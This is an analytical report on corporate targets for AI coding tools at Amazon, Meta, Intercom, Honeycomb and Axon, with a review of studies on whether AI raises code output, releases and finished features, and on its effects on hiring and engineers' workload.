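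Amazon also set a company-wide target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Managers can use a system called Clarity to see how often employees use AI tools, and Amazon considers AI use in evaluations and promotions, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Much Are You Using Our AI?*, which relayed a report by The Information.

A group of Amazon employees built a leaderboard, KiroRank, that scored colleagues on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. The prize was an internal badge, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Some employees climbed the ranking by having AI agents carry out pointless tasks, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, and Amazon had to pay for the computing power. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

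*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon told staff their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but that several employees told the Financial Times they suspected managers were watching anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon's assurance is compatible with The Information's report if reviewers considered whether people used AI but ignored the number of tokens. Most engineers would have had trouble telling whether they were being judged on AI use or on token counts, and running an agent overnight was an easy way to protect themselves from a poor review in either case.

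Meta had a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which an employee had built to rank about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or over 700 million per worker. Meta stopped it in April 2026, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy use. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. If so, Meta was paying twice as much for at least five times the work. But this is one manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer, and a weaker engineer might not improve by using as many tokens.

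Uber had used up its annual budget for certain AI coding tools by April 2026. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear link between AI spending and successful products.

Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked employees to stop using AI "just for the sake of using AI", the Miami Herald reported. Amazon said the leaderboard had been an informal project and was never meant to encourage pointless use. On Axon's August earnings call, Isner used almost the same words as Treadwell about Axon.

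### What Amazon told its engineers in October

Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers on 27 October 2026. The guidance is more mixed than the retreat from AI targets that many readers took it to be. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presented a memo in which the company's senior engineers called token counts, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed". They preferred to judge people by long-term results for customers and the business. Amazon had used the cruder measures because those results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other factors.

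The same engineers wrote that AI would be at the centre of software engineering and that anyone not yet using it should start as soon as possible. They had found that the flawed measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that teams which neither adopted AI nor raised their output were falling behind. They considered it appropriate to use the numbers, with care, when thinking about careers and performance. Tilo (2026) pointed out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the engineers did not say whether the numbers count in formal reviews or promotions.

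The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because teams that were already good may have adopted AI first. The correlation could also fade as people learn what their managers look at. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon advises managers to study the 10th percentile of AI users to find out why they use it so little, and the 90th to check that their results match their usage. Managers may learn a lot from those conversations, but engineers who want to avoid them have a reason to use slightly more tokens.

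Amazon's most useful change may be letting engineers report when current AI tools don't help their work, since a company that only rewards AI use is unlikely to find this out. Amazon asks these engineers to document why and tell a manager, and will treat this as "a finding, not a failing".

Amazon now uses a measure called normalised deployments. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* describes a related measure, which compares the number of features a team releases in each short work cycle with its own past rate. In pilots with more than 50 of Amazon's retail teams, the median gain was 4.5 times. The 25 teams that changed their working practices as well as their tools did better than those that added AI to their old routine. Amazon had not handpicked the engineers, but the teams that were willing to reorganise may have been the stronger ones. Amazon sells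 the AI coding tool Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large gain.

### Intercom aims to double its output

In mid-2025, Darragh Curran, technology chief at the customer service software company Intercom, asked its whole R&D team to become twice as productive within 12 months. He made the request in an email, *2×*, which Intercom later published. Doubling productivity is a 50% compression target in Axon's terms, five times Axon's minimum.

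Curran wanted to measure how long an idea takes to reach customers but saw no practical way to do so, so he chose the average number of merged pull requests per engineer per month, which he called "potentially flawed but pragmatic". The figure had already risen about 20% in a year. It also rises when a designer or an AI agent makes a change, so it could double without any engineer working twice as fast. Curran welcomed this because he wanted to improve the whole system.

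He expected AI tools to make people about 50% faster at their existing work. Intercom would need a further one-third gain to reach double. He hoped to achieve this by cutting the time people spend waiting for one another, letting non-engineers fix small problems themselves, and giving agents large batches of simple chores, such as deleting unused code.

Intercom made the goal part of what it expects from engineers, designers and product managers. Curran planned changes to performance reviews but announced no bonus. He recognised that people could game the measure and warned against comparing two individuals on it alone. Managers were to give people time to learn, even if that sometimes meant a later deadline, and Curran would spend at least one week a month working alongside the engineering teams.

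Honeycomb, a smaller software company that followed Intercom's example, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that Intercom reached its goal in nine months. By then Intercom had a dedicated team for the project and a shared library of 267 "skills", which are reusable instructions for coding agents. The library and its plugins had 153 contributors, or 31% of R&D, which implies an R&D staff of about 490, less than a quarter the size of Axon's. Intercom had also asked its auditors early on what evidence they would need if AI approved code changes. By April 2026, AI was approving 19.2% of code changes.

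Code quality does not seem to have fallen. Intercom had to undo 0.53% of AI-written changes to its back-end code (the part that runs on servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Downtime from faulty code changes fell 35% while the company released code twice as often. Honeycomb warned that the comparison may be unfair, because people may be left with the harder changes. The fall in downtime is better evidence, since it covers both AI-written and human-written changes.

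### Honeycomb can't say how much was AI

Honeycomb makes software that helps engineers see what their systems are doing. In August 2025, its founders asked everyone in the company to aim to double their productivity within a year, citing Curran's email as their inspiration. They presented it as a team effort, and the company supported engineers in using Claude Code but did not require it. Honeycomb merged about 30 pull requests a day on its busiest weekdays in early 2025 and about 74 in April 2026. The company acknowledges that it merged roughly half as many on an average day.

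Several other things changed during this period. In January 2026 Honeycomb moved engineers towards new products, where AI helps more. It also hired engineers and invested in its internal tools. In February, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Between January and March, the number of people using Claude Code at Honeycomb rose only from 59 to 64, but the average user went from 21 sessions a month to 70. Honeycomb thinks its engineers had become confident enough to hand over whole tasks instead of supervising each step.

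The timing suggests that the new model, Opus 4.6, caused the speedup, but the reorganisation had happened only weeks before. Intercom also sped up that month, and several of its engineers credited Opus 4.6 too, though they couldn't separate its effect from that of the company's own push. Two companies speeding up at once makes a shared cause more likely, but it doesn't show what effect the model would have had without the targets.

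Some of the extra AI work also replaced human work. Before February, Honeycomb's engineers made about 120 changes a week without recorded AI help. That fell to between 60 and 80, while AI-assisted changes rose from almost none to between 150 and 200. These counts are unreliable because engineers can turn off the AI labels. One of the heaviest users, who used 199 million tokens in 30 days, had done this, so none of their code was labelled and a ranking by AI-labelled code would have put them last.

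Honeycomb also published its incident counts, which rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Per code change, incidents were roughly 30% lower than before in the first quarter and 15% higher in the second. None was a spectacular AI-caused failure, such as a deleted database. But customers and on-call engineers experience the total number of incidents, which had nearly tripled by the second quarter.

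### Should companies make people use AI?

Managers who favour requiring AI use mostly argue that habits change too slowly otherwise. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's token rankings but agreed that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Developers at Intercom said they hadn't tried new tools mainly because they lacked time. A mandate can help with that if staff are also allowed to delay other work.

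People who adopt AI late can also hold back their colleagues. If one engineer starts producing three times as many changes and the reviewers still work as before, the changes pile up. The Amazon pilots fit this argument, since the teams that gained most had changed how they worked together, which is hard to do while some members are opting out.

People who refuse a tool are sometimes right about it. AI's share of new code at Honeycomb reached 18% in June 2025 but fell to 8% by October, despite the founders' letter in August. Engineers had tried the tools, found them more trouble than they were worth, and came back when the tools and models improved. Requiring them to continue in the autumn might have wasted their time, or given them practice that helped them in February. Honeycomb's experience somewhat supports the second view, because engineers who had been using Claude Code for months could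 teach the others.

Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards because of wasted computing and bad publicity, but both still wanted their staff to use AI. Their decisions are therefore evidence against ranking people by usage, but not against requiring them to learn the tools. There is a fairly strong case for making people try AI, with time set aside to learn, but only a weak one for scoring them on how much they use it.

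### How does Axon compare?

| Company | What it asked for | What it counted | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Everyone uses AI | Use by team and project | AI questions in reviews; limits on new staff |
| Coinbase | Engineers sign up within a week | Sign-ups | Dismissal |
| Amazon | Over 80% of developers use AI weekly | Tool use and deployments | Badges until May 2026; reportedly promotions |
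| Intercom | R&D doubles its output in a year | Merged pull requests per engineer | Part of job expectations |
| Honeycomb | Everyone aims to double productivity in a year | Merged pull requests | None described |
| Axon | Every squad saves at least 10% | "Compression", which it has not defined | Company shares; penalty not disclosed |

Axon's scheme is closest to Intercom's because both companies ask for results and leave staff some choice about how to get them. Axon asks for much less, and the 25% average that Kunins reported is plausible by comparison. The median Honeycomb engineer merged about 45% more pull requests after February 2026, or a saving of about 31% if the pull requests stayed the same size. But Honeycomb considers itself an outlier. It cites a study of roughly 400 companies by DX, a firm that measures developer productivity, in which the average gain was about 8%. That is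 a saving of roughly 7%, which is below Axon's minimum.

Axon is stricter because it applies its minimum to every squad. Intercom set a goal for the average, so a team with little use for AI could fall short while others made up the difference. Honeycomb found that its gains were concentrated among its fastest engineers, and it advises more caution the closer the work gets to stored data. Axon's evidence and firmware squads do that kind of work. They would benefit most from a rule like Amazon's that lets engineers report where AI doesn't help, but Kunins mentioned no such exception.

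Axon also offers a much larger reward for a number that is harder to check. Amazon's employees wasted computing power to earn a badge, while Axon's could earn company shares by inflating an estimate. Intercom's measure has flaws too, but anyone with access to its code can count the merged pull requests.

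## Does AI raise what software teams deliver, or only how much code they write?

AI raises both, but the best studies of 2026 found a much larger increase in code than in finished software. One reason is that code review slows delivery when engineers submit more code and more of it needs correcting. Axon's reported 25% saving could therefore be ordinary or remarkable, depending on the stage of the work at which its squads measure it.

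### A company that doubled its pull requests

The closest case to Axon's is a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but its product, the date of the announcement and the measure all match Intercom. If it is Intercom, the paper is a more careful account of the same success and should not count as a second one.

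The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Developers who worked there at both dates increased their pull requests by slightly more than the average, so the company did not reach the target by hiring faster programmers.

Working out how much of this came from AI is harder. The first people to adopt the tools were already far more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would attribute that existing advantage to AI. He and colleagues instead compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rose 30% while those colleagues' rose 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). Economists call this a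 difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" because people start using AI at different times. It assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed at the same rate as their colleagues'. The two groups did follow similar paths before adoption, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

The announcement itself changed little. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and rose further with heavier use, for a combined gain of about 46% by April 2026. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly result from high productivity, since people who ship more code have more occasions to use AI.

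The 46% estimate could be too high or too low. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, give an average gain of 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. But output also rose in early 2026 among developers with no recorded AI use, so the comparison may understate AI's effect. Better models or AI reviewers may have helped everyone at once, and about a third of the supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output by between 46% and the full 109%.

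The evidence suggests that developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers submitted about 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

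Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

The gain was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of about $10,000 per developer per year.

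### Who checked the extra code?

The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
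| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the rise. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first saved work to completion before the rise, at least about 114 hours at the peak, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

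The data don't suggest a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the lost human comments may have caught little of importance, or AI reviewers may have found the same faults. But these measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to change in three years. Reviewing code also teaches engineers what their colleagues have built, which a count of undone changes doesn't measure.

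Human review has declined in open-source AI projects too, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

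### Do companies finish more features?

He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they could not say how much finished work the extra pull requests represented. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, could follow the work further using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The data cover 300 million work events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. These events include code changes, calendar meetings and entries in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks and mark them finished.

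They used the same kind of comparison as He and colleagues, applied to whole companies:

1. They dated each company's adoption of AI. In earlier work on Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton used the day a company began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor.
2. They measured how the company's work changed after that date.
3. They subtracted the change over the same period at companies that adopted later or not at all.
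4. They did this separately for AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, and for coding agents.

The method depends on adoption dates being more or less accidental. Chen and Stratton argue that they are, because the security checks, legal approval and trials involved in buying software take longer at some companies than at others for reasons unrelated to growth. But a company expecting a busy year might hurry the purchase, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

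After companies adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Assistants had much smaller effects. These figures are averages across everyone at the company, including people who never opened the tool, which helps explain why they are lower than the gains for individual users.

Finished work hardly changed after companies adopted agents. Chen and Stratton counted completed Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. So at most about half of the increase in pull requests turned into finished work, and probably much less. To check whether teams were finishing larger tasks rather than more of them, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each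 issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

The bottleneck was code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the quantity and the quality of code, so reviewers can face more changes and more work on each one.

A hypothetical team submits 100 pull requests a week. Each review takes half an hour and a fifth of the changes need a second review, so the team spends 60 hours a week on reviews. Agents then raise submissions to 123, in line with the study. If each review now takes 33 minutes and 30% of changes need a second one, the team needs 88 hours. In the original 60 hours, it could finish only 84 changes a week, fewer than it did without AI. Engineers can use the time they save on writing code to do the extra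 reviews, but then the company has not saved that time.

Jellyfish has suggested other reasons why an earlier version of the study found no significant rise in features. Teams may be spending the time saved on testing or tidying old code, companies may be keeping AI away from their most important projects, or it may be too early. Better testing and tidier code would be a real benefit, but would not show up in a count of finished issues. Jellyfish sells tools for finding where work gets stuck, though the researchers say it reviewed their paper only to protect confidential data.

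The two studies can be reconciled. The company that doubled its pull requests gave engineers unlimited AI tools and let AI do much of the reviewing. The typical company in the Jellyfish data probably changed less, and its reviewers limited how much it could deliver. But nobody has shown that the first company's customers received twice as many features.

### How a gain shrinks between code and release

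Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the loss at each stage. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with usage records from its owner, Microsoft. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. By 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately, so a same-year comparison would have hidden part of the effect.

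The researchers used data from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, leaving out the first weeks, when people experiment. They also ran the same test on two tools without AI, to see whether people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. GitHub's paid subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related code changes. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by about 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents that work under a developer's supervision.

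| Increase after adopting | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

A release is a numbered version of a program, packaged for people to use. Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose 145% and releases rose 30%, about a fifth as much. The usual summary of these results puts the ratio at about a sixth, because it compares the same 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity. That comparison is slightly unfair, since only the 180% includes agents.

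The percentages also overstate AI's effect on professionals. Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 50 to 100. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%, half the headline figure. Axon's full-time engineers are probably more like this group than the average GitHub user is.

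To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues treat software as the product of a chain of stages. Engineers at each stage take what the previous stage produced and add work of their own, such as checking it, fitting it together or deciding whether it is ready. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and people do the same amount of work at the next, output there rises by this factor:

[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

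*θ* measures how strongly output at this stage depends on what arrives from the previous one. *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more input from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of human work. If *σ* were high, more code would compensate for having few reviewers. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, which means that more code compensates very poorly for a shortage of reviewers.

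With those values, *ρ* is −3, and doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 43%. Even unlimited output would raise it by only 59%. Applying the formula five times to autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because they chose the two values to fit the same results.

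The formula underestimates the effect of supervised agents on files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents help at several stages, whereas autocomplete only helps people write lines. Companies may therefore lose less of the gain as AI gets better at reviewing, testing and preparing releases. The formula also holds human work at the later stages fixed, but a company can move people to those stages.

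Consumers had not noticeably benefited. More new apps appeared in Apple's and Google's stores and among Chrome extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. This matters less for Axon, which sells to agencies under contract. Demirer and colleagues did not cover that kind of business software.

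### Have the tools outrun the studies?

The best-known evidence against AI coding tools is now mainly of historical interest. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 and found that 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out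 of the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, compared with 6% overall.

More recent results are larger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study of the doubled pull requests, so the tools have improved considerably since those data ended. But the pilot tested a single task with an easily measured result, and no colleague had to approve the code.

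METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that pace it has roughly quadrupled since April 2026, when the latest company data ended. The GitHub results are older still, covering people who adopted agents in 2025.

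Some evidence suggests that large gains from AI can reach an organisation's final product. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a company whose product is AI itself. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's engineers can also score a new model automatically on many tasks, while Axon has to find out whether a camera works in the rain and whether a court will accept the footage.

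The studies support different explanations for why the gains grow. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues saw the effect stay fairly stable for months and then jump when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which points to better models. A study by He and colleagues found that output grew with use, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after any model release. But few non-users were left by then, and the study's method cannot detect an improvement that reached everyone in the same month. Better models and more use probably each explain part of the growth.

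### What would a 25% saving have to measure?

Cutting the time work takes by 25% means a third more output from the same hours. Converting the studies' results the same way shows which measures could plausibly produce Axon's figure.

| Result | Increase in output | Equivalent compression |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer (He and colleagues) | 46% | 32% |
| The same, in code from before 2022 | 12%, not significant | 11% |
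| Pull requests after adopting agents (Chen and Stratton) | 23% | 19% |
| Finished issues after adopting agents (Chen and Stratton) | At most 12% | At most 11% |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% | 23% |
| Axon's reported average | 33% | 25% |

If Axon's squads measure pull requests or time spent programming, a 25% increase is quite believable. A 25% increase in finished features would be about three times the largest increase consistent with Chen and Stratton's estimates for the average company. The GitHub figure for releases is closer to 25%, but it averages across many part-time and hobby programmers. Axon may be well above average, particularly since it removed layers of management at the same time. Newer tools can't explain the difference, because Kunins gave the 25% figure in April 2026, just as the data in the company studies were ending.

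Delivery to customers would probably speed up less than programming. By Demirer and colleagues' formula, a third more pull requests leads to about 14% more releases, equivalent to a compression of 12%. This estimate is rough because they fitted the formula to an older kind of tool and to public code. At 12%, the average squad would still be just above Axon's 10% minimum, but a squad that only just met the minimum in pull requests would be well below it in releases.

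The squads' own estimates of their savings would not answer the question. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, and the typical respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that nobody much needs. A squad that counts the time the dashboard would have taken by hand can report a large saving on work of little value.

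Axon could check its figure with records that most software companies already keep. If the saving is real, each squad should be finishing about a third more issues of the same size per hour of staff time, including time for review and later repairs. Squads could split issues into smaller ones if they knew Axon was counting them, so the check would be most reliable for work finished before Axon announced the check.

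Squads that build new web services are most likely to keep the saving, because their code is recent and they can release it without manufacturing anything. Squads that maintain older systems may struggle to reach even 10%. None of these studies covered hardware, where faster programming may not lead to an earlier launch.

Suppose a camera takes 18 months to develop. The whole project spends five of those months waiting for firmware, and the other 13 go on prototypes, factory tooling, certification and field trials. If AI cuts the programming time by 40%, the camera is ready two months sooner, which saves 11% of the total. To save 25% of the calendar time, the squad would have to cut the programming time by 90%. It could reach its target much more easily if Axon counted the firmware engineers' hours instead, but with a 40% cut in programming time, the police would still wait 16 months for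 the camera.

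## What do the targets mean for engineers' jobs, hiring and workload?

So far, Axon seems to have changed whom it hires and what its engineers do more than how many it employs. In April 2026, Kunins described a plan to retrain most of his staff, in which the small group of "Jedis" would spread their habits to the large middle group. He didn't say how long the middle group has to adapt or what will happen to people who keep avoiding AI.

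### Hiring at both ends

Kunins told Provn that Axon was "barbelling" its hiring towards new graduates and very experienced engineers who already work fluently with AI. He didn't give his reasons, but new graduates are cheaper and have fewer habits to unlearn, while veterans are better at spotting an agent's mistakes. The policy is worst for engineers with five or ten years' experience and little practice with agents, because Axon is less keen to hire them. Those already at Axon are probably much of the group it is trying to convert to working with AI.

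Axon now interviews candidates in what it calls an "eyes-on" session, in which they use coding agents live. This replaces the traditional coding interview, in which a candidate solves a small programming problem unaided while an interviewer watches. Kunins cares less than he used to about which programming languages a candidate knows.

Axon also sets a homework assignment for every role above entry level. Candidates work on a new problem in public safety and then defend their answer in a fast group discussion. Kunins praised people who, without being asked, had arranged to ride along with police officers or sat in at a 911 call centre. A final interview tests how candidates think through an unfamiliar product.

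These tests suit the work better than the old one, because Axon's engineers now spend much of their time telling agents what to build and checking the result. They also favour people with free evenings and access to good AI tools. An engineer whose current employer bans coding agents could fail the live session for lack of practice. Kunins admitted that Axon still struggles to attract enough candidates from non-traditional backgrounds, and long unpaid homework is unlikely to attract more of them.

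### Has Axon cut engineering jobs?

Axon's accounts up to March 2026 show almost no sign of R&D job cuts. The company recorded $31.8 million of severance costs in 2025, all in the last three months of the year. Of this, $28.7 million was for sales, general and administrative staff, $2.0 million was for staff who make products and provide services, and only $1.1 million was for R&D. Even if the average R&D package was just $50,000, that would cover 22 people.

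Axon's severance costs for the whole company were $2.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). About $0.2 million of that was in the cost of sales, so R&D's share was at most about $1.9 million, or 1% of R&D spending that quarter.

In its notes on these costs, Axon says they consisted of shares, cash and benefits. It doesn't give a reason for the departures or mention AI. The timing fits Isner's account of removing management layers, which began in mid-2025. A few well-paid managers with large share awards could account for much of the money, though that is a guess. The small R&D figure makes it unlikely that coding agents were the main cause.

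Axon's R&D payroll was still growing quickly in early 2026. Salaries, benefits and bonuses were $21.3 million higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, compared with an average quarterly rise of $19.7 million during 2025. Axon attributed the first-quarter increase mainly to more staff and higher wages. Kunins was already reporting a 25% saving by April, so his squads had achieved most of it while the payroll was growing.

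Axon can shrink its workforce without paying severance by letting contractors' terms run out or by not replacing people who resign. Severance figures would not include these reductions. The figures also end six months before Fortune reported the mandatory targets.

### Where does the work of 500 people go?

With a 25% saving, Axon could employ 1,500 people to build what 2,000 built before, keep all 2,000 and build a third more, or do something in between.

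A growing company can instead hire fewer people, which is less visible than dismissals. Suppose Axon wants 30% more output from R&D next year, roughly in line with its revenue growth. It would need 2,600 people without AI but only 1,950 with a 25% saving, slightly fewer than it started with. Axon would not have to dismiss anyone, but it would not create the 600 jobs that the growth would otherwise have required.

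Axon can't turn the whole productivity gain into lower costs, because it has promised squads half of their savings in shares and has to pay for the AI tools. The rise from about 2,000 people in April to 2,200 in October suggests it has mostly chosen to build more. If the 25% still holds, those 2,200 can do work that would once have taken more than 2,900 people.

This choice depends on growth. When orders rise by a third each year, managers have plenty of uses for spare engineering time. Axon cut its growth forecast in November 2026, but only to about 30%, and for reasons unrelated to software. If growth fell to 10%, the same 25% saving would leave it with several hundred more engineers than it needed. Engineers who prove they can work faster are therefore taking a risk, and the stock pool only partly compensates them for it.

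### Are junior developers losing out?

Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers held steady or grew, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. To allow for this, the researchers compared occupations within the same company, so that company-wide downturns would not affect the result. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI still fell 13% relative to those in less exposed jobs. The pattern also held when the researchers left out technology companies. But the decline began well before coding agents could do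 much of a junior developer's work, so it is hard to attribute the early part to AI.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses CVs and job adverts from 285,000 American companies to compare companies that adopted generative AI with those that didn't. It counts a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. Within about six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by a little under a tenth relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more of them.

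Axon would probably count as an adopter, because it has advertised for an "AI Evangelist" and for engineers to build its internal AI platform. But companies that post such adverts may differ from others in many ways, and some may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software development, to official records, and could rule out an average change of more than about 1%. The data end in 2024, so they cover chatbots rather than today's agents, and an average across all ages could hide losses among young workers.

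Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI is reducing the hiring of junior developers in the United States, but the size of the effect is unclear. Kunins says he prefers new graduates, which is the opposite of that trend. He gave no numbers, and a company can favour graduates while hiring fewer people overall. Outsiders could test his claim by comparing how many entry-level engineers Axon hired in 2024 and 2026.

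### Does AI make the work lighter?

Axon's engineers don't seem to have publicly described working under the targets. The closest evidence is the company's 2025 staff survey, in which more than 88% said they were proud to work at Axon and 84% said they would recommend it. The survey covered the whole company and came before Kunins announced the 10% rule.

Axon also reported losing less than 1% of its valued staff in 2025. That figure covers only people who had top ratings in the previous performance review, so it can't show whether slower adopters are leaving.

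Kunins argues that agents make engineering more skilled, because engineers now learn to direct and check work much earlier in their careers. Many engineers would gladly do this instead of writing routine code. Whether their week gets easier depends on what fills the time they save.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending 20 writing code, six reviewing colleagues' code and 14 on everything else. Agents cut the writing to eight hours, but the extra code doubles the reviewing to 12. The same work now takes 34 hours, a saving of 15%, which comfortably beats Axon's minimum. If the engineer fills the other six hours with more of the same mix, output rises by 18% and reviewing takes 14 hours a week instead of six. The engineer still works 40 hours, but spends much more of that time closely checking code written by colleagues or agents.

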